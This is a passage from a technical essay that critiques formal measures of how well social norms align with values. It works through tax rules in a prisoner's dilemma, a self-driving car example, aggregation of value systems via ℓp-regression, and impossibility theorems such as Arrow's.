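$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = \frac{x'-x}{\max\{x',x\}} \tag{10}$$

The easiest way to see what they reward is to score a single untaxed round. Suppose both players have 12 when it starts:

| Round | New state | Eq. 7 | Eq. 8 | Eq. 9 | Eq. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (18, 18) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
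| Only $\beta$ defects | (12, 21) | -0.43 | 0 | -0.21 | 0 |
| Only $\alpha$ defects | (21, 12) | -0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Only Equation 7 treats the two players alike. Equation 9 is supposed to favour personal gain "only if equality is not lower", but it gives $\alpha$ a positive score for the round in which $\alpha$'s defection ended the equality. It subtracts $\beta$'s growth rate from $\alpha$'s, so $\alpha$ scores higher by getting ahead of $\beta$. Equation 10 ignores equality, as Sierra and colleagues state when they introduce it. Equation 8 multiplies the equality of the new state by $\alpha$'s growth. Nobody's total ever falls in this game, so the product is never negative and no tax could count as misaligned under this equation.

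Sierra and colleagues vary which actions are open to each player, have the players choose among them at random, and estimate each score from 20,000 sampled games. Under Equation 7, the incremental tax ranks first whenever one player always makes the same choice and the other picks at random. Under Equations 8 and 9, the three norms tie unless $\beta$ always defects and $\alpha$ picks at random, in which case the incremental tax again ranks first. When both players pick at random, the published table shows a tie under every reading.

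### Why only the first and last states count

The results for Equation 7 are easy to check by hand. Write $D(s) = |x-y|/\max\{x,y\}$ for the inequality of a state, which is 0 when the players are equal and 1 when one of them has everything. (At the start both have nothing and the fraction is $0/0$. Setting it to 0 is natural, and any other choice would shift all three norms' scores by the same amount.) Equation 7 is then $D(s) - D(s')$, and along a path every state except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

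$$[D(s_0)-D(s_1)] + [D(s_1)-D(s_2)] + \dots + [D(s_{l-1})-D(s_l)] = D(s_0) - D(s_l)$$

Suppose there is no tax, $\alpha$ always cooperates, and $\beta$ defects, cooperates, then defects again. The totals go from (0, 0) to (0, 9), then (6, 15), then (6, 24), and the inequality goes from 0 to 1, then 0.6, then 0.75. The three preferences are -1, 0.4 and -0.15. They add up to -0.75, which is the starting inequality minus the final one.

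So the ten-round score needs only the final totals. If $\alpha$ always cooperates and $\beta$ defects in five of the ten rounds, they are:

| Norm | Final totals | Final inequality | Degree of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n_0$ | 30 and 75 | 0.60 | -0.060 |
| $n_1$ | 15 and 35 | 0.571 | -0.057 |
| $n_2$ | 20 and 50 | 0.60 | -0.060 |

This reproduces the published ranking, in which $n_1$ is first and the other two tie. The margin is 0.003. Since $\beta$ picks at random, the number of defections varies from game to game. An exact average over all the possibilities gives -0.0590, -0.0564 and -0.0590, a margin of 0.0026. With 20,000 games, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.0001, small enough to detect this margin. With 100 games it would be about 0.0015, and the ranking could easily come out wrong. If $\alpha$ always defects instead, the margin is larger, about 0.017.

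The scores are close to zero partly because they are divided by the number of rounds. If $\beta$ defects half the time, the final inequality without tax is 0.60 after either ten rounds or a hundred, but the score moves from -0.060 to -0.006, closer to neutral. In ten rounds, no norm can score below -0.1 under Equation 7, although the scale nominally runs to -1.

No norm can score above 0, because the players start out equal. A 100% tax reaches that maximum by leaving both players with nothing. The incremental tax also reduces their wealth, leaving them with 50 between them instead of 105, and the money it collects disappears from the model. This is not an objection to Equation 7 as a measure of equality, but anyone who also cares about prosperity has to score that separately.

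The same cancellation is well known in reinforcement learning. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains it for potential shaping, a way of adding bonuses to an agent's reward. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ on states and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over $T$ moves the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the path never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term vanishes and every policy collects the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The bonuses can therefore speed up learning without changing which policies are best. But if an agent's only reward were a change in equality of this form, it would have no incentive to raise or lower equality.

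The cancellation also has the advantage that no policy can raise its shaped return by going round in a loop, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Preferences that don't cancel may lack this protection. If Equation 10 is applied to wealth that can fall as well as rise, someone who goes from 10 to 5, then to 7.5, and back to 10 scores -0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, a gain of about 0.08 for ending up where they started. Each repeat of the loop adds the same amount.

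### Two results that the formulas do not give

Under Equation 7, the three norms do not tie when both players choose at random, contrary to the published result. An exact calculation over all possible games gives -0.0279 for $n_0$, -0.0234 for $n_1$ and -0.0279 for $n_2$. The incremental tax, $n_1$, leads by 0.0045, which is more than the 0.0026 difference that the same table treats as a ranking when $\alpha$ always cooperates. Sampling error is far too small to explain the published tie.

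Sierra and colleagues explain the tie by saying that when both sides play randomly, the result is an egalitarian society, in which no tax can increase inequality. Random play gives both players the same *expected* total, but in most games one of them is ahead after ten rounds, and Equation 7 measures the inequality of each game before averaging. If $\alpha$ finishes 9 ahead in one game and $\beta$ finishes 9 ahead in the next, the average lead is zero, but both games were unequal. The incremental tax makes those leads smaller.

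The fixed tax multiplies every gain by two thirds, and all four readings are built from ratios, so this common factor cancels. If players start with nothing, $n_2$ must therefore tie with $n_0$ under every reading and every set of actions. But the published table puts $n_0$ ahead of $n_2$ in at least two cases that use Equation 10. The fixed tax could make a difference if players started with savings, but Sierra and colleagues describe the states as accumulated gains and mention no savings.

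This makes the table more useful as an illustration of how to use the definitions than as evidence about taxes, but it doesn't affect the definitions.

### A good world that scores zero

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) adapts the framework and applies it to a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe, or in an accident. The two norms are to always drive slowly and to drive fast when it is safe. For the value of safety, moving from safe to unsafe scores -0.2, and moving from unsafe to an accident scores -0.4.

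The car that always drives slowly stays safe throughout. Its safety never changes, so its degree of alignment is 0. The fast norm gets about -0.22, so the slow norm ranks higher, as it should. But 0 is an odd score for a car that never puts anyone in danger. A car that starts out wrecked and stays wrecked also gets 0, while one that starts out unsafe and becomes safe gets a positive score, so the highest scores go to cars that were unsafe at some point.

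The problem comes from scoring *change*. It matters little when comparing two norms that start from the same state, because the starting state contributes equally to both scores. Relative alignment was designed for that comparison, and here it favours driving slowly by about 0.22. But a single score is misleading as a verdict on whether a norm is aligned, which is how Sierra and colleagues invite people to read it when they equate positive numbers with alignment. Comparing scores between places is also misleading, since a country that has been equal for a century and stays that way scores lower than one that has just become slightly less unequal.

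### Scoring states instead

The obvious repair is to score how good each state is, and not how much better it is than the previous one. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, did this for the same prisoner's dilemma. They kept the formula for the degree of alignment but changed the preference for equality to

$$\mathsf{Prf}(s,s') = 1 - 2 \cdot \frac{|x'-y'|}{x'+y'}$$

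which depends only on the state reached. They derived it from the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, and rescaled it so that perfect equality scores 1 and complete inequality scores -1. Their reason was that the players start from perfect equality, so that monitoring the disparity that develops is more helpful than comparing consecutive states.

With this preference, the order of events matters. Suppose again that $\alpha$ always cooperates and $\beta$ defects in five of the ten rounds, without tax. If $\beta$ cooperates for the first five rounds and defects for the last five, the average score is 0.70. If $\beta$ defects first and cooperates afterwards, the average is -0.58, because $\alpha$ has nothing for the first five rounds. Both games end with $\alpha$ at 30 and $\beta$ at 75, and Equation 7 gives both a score of -0.060.

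Two years later the same pair took a different route. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) represent each value by a function $f_v$ that gives every state a score from -1 to 1, and define the alignment of a normative system $N$ as the expected score of the *final* state:

$$\mathsf{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_v\big(out(\mathcal{P}^N)\big)\right]$$

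Here $\mathcal{P}^N$ is a random path under $N$, and $out$ gives its last state. All paths begin in the same initial state, and in practice a computer simulates many of them for a fixed number of steps. Montes and Sierra chose the final state because they wanted to judge norms by their ultimate consequences. They mention that one could instead score every visited state and take the average or minimum of the scores. They then use the final-state formula to search for good tax rules.

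This change is smaller than it looks. If the preference is a difference, $f_v(s') - f_v(s)$, and all paths share the initial state $s_0$ and the length $l$, then the cancellation turns the 2019 score into

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_v(s_l)] - f_v(s_0)}{l}$$

Under these conditions, the 2019 and 2022 definitions always agree about which of two norms is better, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a constant doesn't change a ranking. The 2022 definition is still an improvement because a society that stays equal now gets a high score, and the score no longer shrinks as the number of steps grows.

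Neither definition covers what happens along the way, so a modeller who wants to count it has to include the intermediate states. Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, average the scores of all the states a path visits, so that its length makes no difference. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a sum instead, so the alignment of a road trip is the sum of the scores of its segments. A sum suits negative effects that accumulate, but with positive scores it favours long paths, and twenty months at 0.1 score higher than one month at 1. That paper scores pairs of a state and an action, so a modeller can penalise an act itself, such as lying.

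### Three rules for a reservoir

A small example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Two villages share a reservoir, and $f$ measures how equitably they share the water. At the start, $f$ is 0.6, and the authorities are considering three rules for the next three months.

Under *fixed shares*, equity stays at 0.6. Under *repairs first*, one village loses its water for two months while its pipes are mended, so equity is -0.8 in both months. It then rises to 0.8 because the distribution is fairer than before. Under *open taps*, both villages take as much water as they want, and equity is perfect for two months, then falls to 0.5 when the reservoir runs low.

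| Method | Fixed shares | Repairs first | Open taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0 | **0.07** | -0.03 |
| Final state | 0.6 | **0.8** | 0.5 |
| Average of the states reached | 0.6 | -0.27 | **0.83** |
| Worst state reached | **0.6** | -0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average change, weights 1, ½, ¼ | 0 | -0.57 | **0.16** |
| Average change, weights 1, 2, 3 | 0 | **0.57** | -0.18 |

Each rule ranks first under at least one method. The first two rows necessarily agree, and their results depend heavily on when counting stops, since *repairs first* ranks last after two months and first after three.

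The last two rows concern weighting by time. Sierra and colleagues suggest that a modeller might give more weight to the distant future, and Montes and Sierra mention the usual alternative, which is to discount it. Applied to changes, the two have opposite effects. Discounting counts an early loss at nearly full weight and the later recovery at less. For a path that never ends, the discounted sum of the changes works out as

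$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)\big] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} f(s_t) \; - \; f(s_0)$$

which is a weighted average of the states reached, minus the initial state. (In potential shaping, the later state carries an extra factor of $\gamma$, and that is why everything cancels there.) Discounting therefore brings the intermediate states back into the score, although a world that stays exactly as good as it was still gets 0.

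If later changes get more weight, the intermediate states enter the sum with a minus sign, so a slump in the middle raises the score, provided the recovery comes late. Someone who cares about the distant future should therefore weight the states rather than the changes.

Averaging the states detects the two dry months in this example, but it can miss a shorter disaster. If equity is perfect for eleven months and -0.8 in the twelfth, the average is 0.85, well above the 0.6 of fixed shares. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make the same objection about drought, arguing that a distribution that at some point leaves people without enough water for basic needs should be ruled out, however equitable it is on average. They add two kinds of restriction. One sets a threshold $\tau$ that every state on the path has to reach. The other allows only moves that lead to a state within $\epsilon$ of the best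 one available then.

However, the threshold protects only what the score measures. In their simulation, a tanker truck supplies four villages with 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 inhabitants, and the score for equity is 1 minus the Gini index of the water available per person. If the smallest village has no water and everyone else has equal amounts, the Gini index is $25/2335$, or about 0.01, and the state scores 0.99. A state in which everyone is equally short of water scores 1. A rule about basic needs requires a threshold on litres per person in each village.

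### Pooling paths or averaging them one by one

Barez and Torr made another change to the original definition. Sierra and colleagues pool the transitions of all paths and take one average. Barez and Torr first average within each path and then across paths:

$$D_{Align} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{1}{|p|} \sum_{d=1}^{|p|} \mathsf{Prf}(p_I[d],\, p_F[d])$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of paths and $|p|$ is the length of path $p$. They report that the fast car has four possible paths but do not list them. One set that roughly fits their result of -0.22 is staying safe, going from safe to unsafe, going from safe to unsafe to an accident, and going from unsafe to an accident. The averages for these paths are 0, -0.2, -0.3 and -0.4, and the mean of those is -0.225. Averaging all five transitions together instead gives -0.24.

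That difference is minor, but the choice of method can change whether a norm counts as aligned. Suppose a norm leads to two kinds of trip. One ends in a crash after a single move, scored -0.5. The other lasts nine moves, each of which improves safety by 0.1. Pooling the ten moves gives an average of 0.04, so the norm counts as aligned, whereas averaging trip by trip gives -0.2, so it counts as misaligned. The pooled figure describes an average move, and the other describes an average trip. For safety the trip is surely the better unit, because pooling gives little weight to a crash that ends the path early. The two methods give the same result when all paths have the same length, as in the Monte Carlo version.

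### The assumption that everything is equally likely

Computing any of these averages requires knowing how often each path occurs. Sierra and colleagues assume that all transitions are equally likely, and so do Barez and Torr. Both pairs of formulas are meant as a first step, and Sierra and colleagues admit that the assumption is false, since norms make some states more probable than others and people do not choose at random. They suggest giving less probable paths less weight when the probabilities are known.

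In Barez and Torr's example, driving fast takes the car from safe to unsafe with probability 0.8 and from unsafe to an accident with probability 0.6, but their score does not use these probabilities. If the car otherwise stays in its current state, the expected change over two moves is -0.384, or about -0.19 per move. Driving slowly keeps a safe car safe with probability 0.9, and they do not specify what happens the rest of the time. If the car becomes unsafe in the remaining cases, the slow norm scores -0.02 on its first move, so its record is no longer perfect.

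"Equally likely" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people choose each available action equally often, or that each complete path occurs equally often. The two meanings coincide in the prisoner's dilemma, because every round offers the same number of possibilities, but they differ when some choices have more possible consequences than others.

Anna's tax return is such a case. Without the tax, the gap between her and Ben was 50. With the tax, it was 40 if she declared her income, 60 if she hid it successfully and 10 if the inspectors caught her.

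| Assumption | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Each of the three paths equally likely | 36.7 |
| Each action, then each outcome, equally likely | 37.5 |
| Anna maximises her income, detection probability 0.1 | 55 |

The tax looks like a success under both versions of the assumption, but it is a failure under the probabilities from the original example. Another drawback of counting paths is that the result depends on how much detail the modeller includes. If the modeller distinguishes fines that Anna pays promptly from fines that she pays late, there are now four paths, two of them with a gap of 10, so the average gap falls to 30 and the tax looks better.

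The ranking of the three taxes in the prisoner's dilemma depends on random play too. Under all three, a player still earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two selfish players would therefore defect in every round and stay equal, and Equation 7 would give every tax a score of 0. The incremental tax leads only because of rounds in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Such rounds make up half of the total if both players choose at random, but only 18% if each cooperates 90% of the time.

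In their 2020 paper, Montes and Sierra replaced the coin toss with a range of fixed probabilities of cooperating, and with strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's previous move, to find out which combinations of strategies are stable. The 2022 definition uses an expected value, which requires probabilities, and Montes and Sierra obtain these by simulating the agents. Someone still has to decide how the simulated agents behave. If the norm changes their behaviour, as a higher chance of detection did for Anna, the same set of probabilities cannot be used for all the norms being compared.

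## Combining several values and several people

The scores so far have each measured one value from one person's point of view. A real rule affects several values and many people, so whoever has to accept or reject it starts with a table of numbers, one for each person and each value. Sierra and colleagues define four functions for reducing such a table to a single number, and leave the choice of formula to the modeller:

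| Function | What it combines | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | One person's scores for all the values | That person's overall preference |
| $q$ | Everyone's scores for one value | The group's preference for that value |
| $f$ | Everyone's overall preferences | The group's overall preference |
| $g$ | The group's preferences for all the values | The group's overall preference |

A modeller can compute the final number by combining values first, using $p$ and then $f$, or people first, using $q$ and then $g$. With the arithmetic mean, both orders give the same result, because each amounts to adding up the whole table and dividing by the number of entries.

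Other rules can give different answers depending on whether values or people are combined first. Suppose a town moves its security cameras from Ben's street to Anna's. Anna gains security and loses privacy, so she scores the move 1 for security and -1 for privacy. Ben scores it -1 and 1. An official who thinks people are only as well off as their worst score takes the minimum over values and then the mean over people. Anna and Ben each get -1, so the town gets -1. If the official averages over people first, both values score 0, so the minimum is also 0. The first result reflects the fact that both residents lost something, while the second reflects the fact that the town as a whole has as much security and privacy as before.

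Sierra and colleagues add in a footnote that other averages would also agree by both routes. This is true of weighted means if everyone uses the same weights, but not of the median:

| | Security | Privacy | Cost | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | -1 | **1** |
| Ben | 1 | -1 | 1 | **1** |
| Carla | -1 | -1 | -1 | **-1** |
| Median | **1** | **-1** | **-1** | |

The median of the last column is 1, and the median of the bottom row is -1. Two of the three people favour the proposal overall, but two of the three values count against it.

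Even with the mean, the order of combining can change the result when people weight the values differently. Suppose Anna gives security a weight of 0.9 and privacy 0.1, while Ben does the reverse. Moving the cameras now gives each of them 0.8 on the value they weight more heavily and -1 on the other. Both therefore score the move $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.62$, and so does the group if it combines values first. If it combines people first, security and privacy each average -0.1, so the total is -0.1 whatever weights the town then applies, and the town would reject a change that both residents want.

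Combining values first avoids this, since a mean of positive numbers is positive, but it requires knowing how each person weighs the values. Combining people first makes more sense when the weights for the group are already settled, for example when the law gives privacy priority over cost.

### A product that punishes improvement

Montes and Sierra combine two values, equality and fairness, in a simulated society of 200 agents who pay taxes, ten of whom try to evade them. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index. Fairness means that evaders end up poor, so its score is twice the share of evaders in the poorest fifth of the population, minus 1. Montes and Sierra want a high total only when the society promotes both values, so they multiply the scores. Two negative scores would give a positive product, and they reverse the sign in that case:

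$$F(s) = \begin{cases} -f_{eq}(s)\cdot f_{fair}(s) & \text{if both are negative} \\ f_{eq}(s)\cdot f_{fair}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The correction is not enough. If equality is -0.5, raising fairness from 0.1 to 1 lowers the total from -0.05 to -0.5. The highest possible total at that level of equality is 0, which requires exactly five of the ten evaders to be in the poorest fifth. The total is -0.5 whether all ten or none of them are in that fifth.

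The problem also arises at the start of the simulation. Montes and Sierra draw each agent's initial wealth at random between 0 and 100, which gives a Gini index of about one third and an equality score of about 0.33. Evaders start out no poorer than other agents on average, so about a fifth of them are in the poorest fifth, and the fairness score is about -0.6. The combined score, the product of the two, is about -0.2. A reform that raises equality to 0.9 without changing the share of evaders in the poorest fifth lowers the combined score to about -0.54.

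| Equality | Fairness | Product rule | Mean | Minimum | $\sqrt{(1+f_{eq})(1+f_{fair})}-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0.1 | -0.05 | -0.20 | -0.50 | -0.26 |
| -0.5 | 1 | **-0.50** | 0.25 | -0.50 | 0 |
| 0.33 | -0.6 | -0.20 | -0.13 | -0.60 | -0.27 |
| 0.9 | -0.6 | **-0.54** | 0.15 | -0.60 | -0.13 |

The missing property is monotonicity, which Osman and d'Inverno require of importance weights. It means that a better score on one value should never lower the total. The mean and the minimum are both monotonic, but the mean lets a success on one value offset a failure on the other, and the minimum does not change when only the higher score improves. The last column shows a geometric mean of the two scores, shifted so that it again runs from -1 to 1. This measure is also monotonic, and a complete failure on either value still gives -1, as Montes and Sierra wanted.

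The product rule ranks societies correctly when both scores are positive, and its maximum of 1 still requires perfect equality and perfect fairness. A search that reaches societies with two positive scores may therefore find good norms. But the rule is unreliable for comparing societies that are still failing on one of the values, which is when a designer most needs to know whether a change has helped.

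The two scores can be multiplied before or after averaging over simulations. Montes and Sierra multiply them in each simulated outcome and then average the products. If half the simulations end with equality at 1 and fairness at 0, and the other half the reverse, every product is 0 and so is the average. Averaging each value first and then multiplying gives 0.25, even though no simulation scored above 0 on both values.

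### One parameter between the majority and the outliers

People may disagree about what a value requires, as the two uHelp communities did over fairness, or about how important it is. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a person's value system in two parts. The first contains judgements, from -1 to 1, of how far performing or not performing each action promotes each value. The second contains preferences between values, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference.

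To find a consensus, they look for the value system that is closest to everyone's. For preferences, the distance to minimise is

$$U_p = \left[\sum_{i} w_i \sum_{j,k} \big|P_i[j,k] - P_S[j,k]\big|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

Here $P_i[j,k]$ is how strongly person $i$ prefers value $j$ to value $k$, $P_S[j,k]$ is the consensus, and $w_i$ is the person's influence. A second formula of the same form handles the judgements. Both formulas define $\ell_p$-regression problems, which existing algorithms solve for any $p \geq 1$.

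The parameter $p$ determines how much large disagreements count. Suppose three people rate their preference for one value over another at 0.2, 0.3 and 1. With $p = 1$ the consensus is the median, 0.3, and the third person could have said 0.4 without changing it. With $p = 2$ it is the mean, 0.5. With $p = \infty$ only the largest disagreement counts, so the consensus is 0.6, halfway between the extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first case utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and the last egalitarian, because it minimises the largest individual disagreement.

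They tried the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. For each country, the share of people who said religion was important in their lives became its preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness". Answers about divorce and about same-sex couples as parents became its judgements of two actions, divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. Lera-Leri and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as a finding about Europe. The consensus preference for religiosity came out as follows:

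| $p$ | All countries equal | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| Equally far from both extremes | 0.543 | 0.512 |
| $\infty$ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With $p = 1$, weighting countries by number of people instead of equally changes which value is preferred. It also moves religious citizens' consensus judgement of adoption by same-sex couples from -0.288 to 0.007. The weights can therefore matter as much as the ethical principle. With $p = \infty$, the weights have no effect because the formula reduces to the largest disagreement.

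In the published country scores, the egalitarian consensus of 0.58 is the midpoint between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94, and the other 32 countries' scores do not affect it. Georgia could have raised the consensus to 0.61 by reporting 1, so this setting rewards exaggeration. The utilitarian consensus of 0.504 is one of many equally good solutions, because with an even number of countries, any number between the two middle scores minimises the total disagreement. Those scores are Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51, so the formula does not determine whether Europe slightly prefers religiosity or permissiveness.

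The egalitarian judgements are underdetermined too. The formula minimises the largest disagreement across all judgements, which concerns how non-religious people judge adoption, where Azerbaijan and Iceland are furthest apart. Any other judgement can take any value that doesn't create a larger disagreement. For non-religious people's judgement of divorce, any value from about -0.02 to 0.33 is optimal. Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.234, although 0.155 would be closer to the most distant country. Solving for each judgement separately would fix this.

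It is also questionable whether egalitarians should equalise disagreement, since being far from the consensus is different from being badly off. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, discuss participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In Paris, about 6.5% of the population took part in 2023, and a value system for the whole city could correct for who turned up. Abia and colleagues recommend a high $p$ when a minority needs help, for example to get stairs converted into ramps, and $p = 1$ when the outliers are a small group trying to sabotage the process. But the formula doesn't distinguish between these groups, so someone has to make a value judgement about which outliers deserve attention before choosing $p$.

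Abia and colleagues also object to combining judgements and preferences in separate steps. Suppose two people both put security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. The consensus will put security first and, if it is calculated using the mean, will be neutral about guns, a position neither person holds. Separate averaging is also the people-first route, so it can lead to rejecting a change that Anna and Ben both wanted, moving the cameras.

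Abia and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to leave a value out of the consensus if people interpret it too differently, and another is to split it, for example into "public security" and "private security". A third, which they call minimal decision divergence, chooses the consensus whose ranking of *actions* is closest to the rankings that the individual value systems produce. For Anna and Ben, this would favour moving the cameras. The calculation gets harder as the number of actions grows, and they do not test the principle.

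### Several agreements instead of one

A consensus between people who want opposite things may represent nobody. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let people split into groups, each with its own consensus. Every participant has a tolerance for how far an agreement may be from their own value system. In each round, a program moves each participant's position towards those of the people they are linked to, while their original views pull it back. The program cuts the link between two people when their positions differ by more than either will tolerate, and creates one when their positions come close enough. The groups still linked at the end form the agreements.

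People also resist compromise more on values they care about. Moving someone's judgement from $x_i$ to $x$ carries a penalty of $\left(\frac{x - x_i}{1-\omega_i}\right)^2$, where $\omega_i$ is the weight they give the value. In one example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The plain mean is 3.5. If all four had to agree on one rating, minimising the total penalty would give about 3.1, because the second friend, who cares most about safety, has the most influence. This penalty links judgements to priorities, which $\ell_p$-regression keeps separate, but it also rewards people for overstating their weights. Someone who claims a weight of 0.9 gets 25 times the influence of someone who claims 0.5.

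Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants in a Dutch consultation on energy policy, with five values and six policies. The widest tolerance produced one group, and narrower ones produced 3, 8 and 45. They prefer the result with eight groups, in which one group ranked making the municipality an energy provider for the whole country first and another ranked it last. For 36 countries in the European Values Study, an intermediate tolerance produced two groups, one mostly Western European and the other mostly Eastern European but including Italy and Portugal.

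They report that participants were substantially closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus from $\ell_p$-regression. This is nearly inevitable, because the more groups there are, the closer each agreement can be to its members, and the fit is perfect when everyone has a group of their own. The comparison also uses the cost function that only the new method minimises. The tolerances came from the distances between participants, since nobody had asked them how much they would concede.

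The municipality can learn something from the eight groups that an average would obscure. If the groups lived in different districts, it could adopt a different policy in each. Otherwise it still has to combine eight value systems to choose one energy policy.

### Impossibility theorems

Some objections apply to every aggregation function. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and at least two people, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in it does, that the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person dictates the result.

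Majority preferences between values can form a cycle, even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose Anna ranks equality above privacy above security, Ben ranks privacy above security above equality, and Carla ranks security above equality above privacy. Two of the three then put equality above privacy, two put privacy above security, and two put security above equality.

$\ell_p$-regression can produce this cycle because it finds a consensus for each pair of values separately, without requiring the results to be consistent. With $p = 1$ it follows the majority on each pair and returns the cycle. With $p = 2$ every preference in the cycle has a strength of two thirds. With $p = \infty$ the group is indifferent between all three values. The European experiment could not reveal the problem because it compared only two values. Abia and colleagues criticise the lack of work on the method's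 formal properties, although they note that Lera-Leri et al. (2024) argue that it has some of the classic ones in special cases.

One remedy, the Kemeny rule, is to consider only consistent rankings and choose the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings. This rule violates Arrow's second condition, and for Anna, Ben and Carla it produces a three-way tie between their original rankings.

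A more common reply is that Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, whereas these frameworks use numbers. Averaging numerical scores meets all three conditions. Abia and colleagues mention the economist Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's framework, which admits strengths of preference and comparisons between people. But the reply works only if Anna's 0.2 means the same as Ben's 0.2. Suppose Anna scores a proposal 0.2 and Ben scores it -0.3, so the mean is -0.05 and the proposal fails. If Anna had used 0.4 to express the same opinion, it would have passed. Keeping all scores between -1 and 1 doesn't solve this, because people can use the same scale differently. A shared grounding such as the Gini index makes scores comparable, but only because its designer has decided to measure equality in the same way for everyone.

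In 2018, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley drew on another set of impossibility results, from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Ranking outcomes by total welfare implies that a huge population with barely worthwhile lives can be better than a small, flourishing one, while ranking them by average welfare implies that adding people with good lives can make the world worse. Both implications conflict with common intuitions, and theorems in the field show that no ordering of outcomes can satisfy certain sets of such intuitions. Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not maximise a single objective function. He proposed leaving some outcomes unranked, or assigning probabilities to several rankings.

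The formal frameworks avoid this as long as the set of people stays fixed, but a rule about housing or immigration changes that set. Suppose a town of ten residents, each with a score of 0.8, admits ten newcomers with scores of 0.4, and nobody is worse off. The mean falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so a modeller who uses it will count the rule as a failure. The sum rises from 8 to 12, but a town of a thousand people with scores of 0.01 has a sum of 10, so a modeller who uses the sum would also rank that town above the original one.

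### Values without a common scale

Impossibility theorems assume that each person can at least rank the options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that sometimes people can't. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad should settle the choice, but for many people it would not.

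Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a person has a preferential gap between two options when they neither prefer one nor value both equally. A single score cannot represent such a gap, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation. The review by McKinlay and colleagues also lists incommensurable objectives among the weaknesses of consequentialist approaches.

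People in this position do eventually stay or leave, but their choice doesn't necessarily show how they weighed freedom against money. It can also come from a deadline or a coin toss, and someone who feels the same gap next year may choose differently without having changed their mind about anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people often do put values on a common scale. They propose modelling this as a separate step, after a person evaluates the options by each value separately and before they decide. In this step, the person makes whatever trade-offs the context supports, which may leave some options unranked.

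### Deciding without a single score

Partial orders are the most cautious alternative. They rank one rule above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Take three tax rules with these scores:

| Rule | Equality | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Rule A beats B without anyone having to weigh equality against privacy, but A and C remain unranked. The drawback is that unranked pairs quickly become more common as scores are added. If scores were independent and random, the chance that one of two rules beats the other on all $k$ scores would be $2^{1-k}$, which is one half for two scores, one eighth for four scores (two people with two values each), and one in 512 for ten.

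Rough agreement about weights is sometimes enough to choose between rules. Rule A has a higher weighted mean than C whenever equality's weight is above about 0.58. A group whose members all put that weight between 0.6 and 0.8 can choose A over C without agreeing on a figure, but a group whose estimates run from 0.5 to 0.7 can't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest interval-valued utilities for a similar purpose, along with rewards that keep a separate number for each value. Designers can also compare norms by qualitative rankings, as in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020).

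Under strict priority, the more important value always decides, and less important ones only break ties. This suits rights, since no gain in prosperity can then justify a violation. It works badly for values that come in degrees. If equality has priority, a rule with an equality score of 0.601 and a privacy score of -1 beats rule A, and exact ties are so rare that privacy hardly ever matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the less extreme option of keeping some values within set limits and maximising the others. A town could require a privacy score of at least 0, then choose the remaining rule with the highest equality score.

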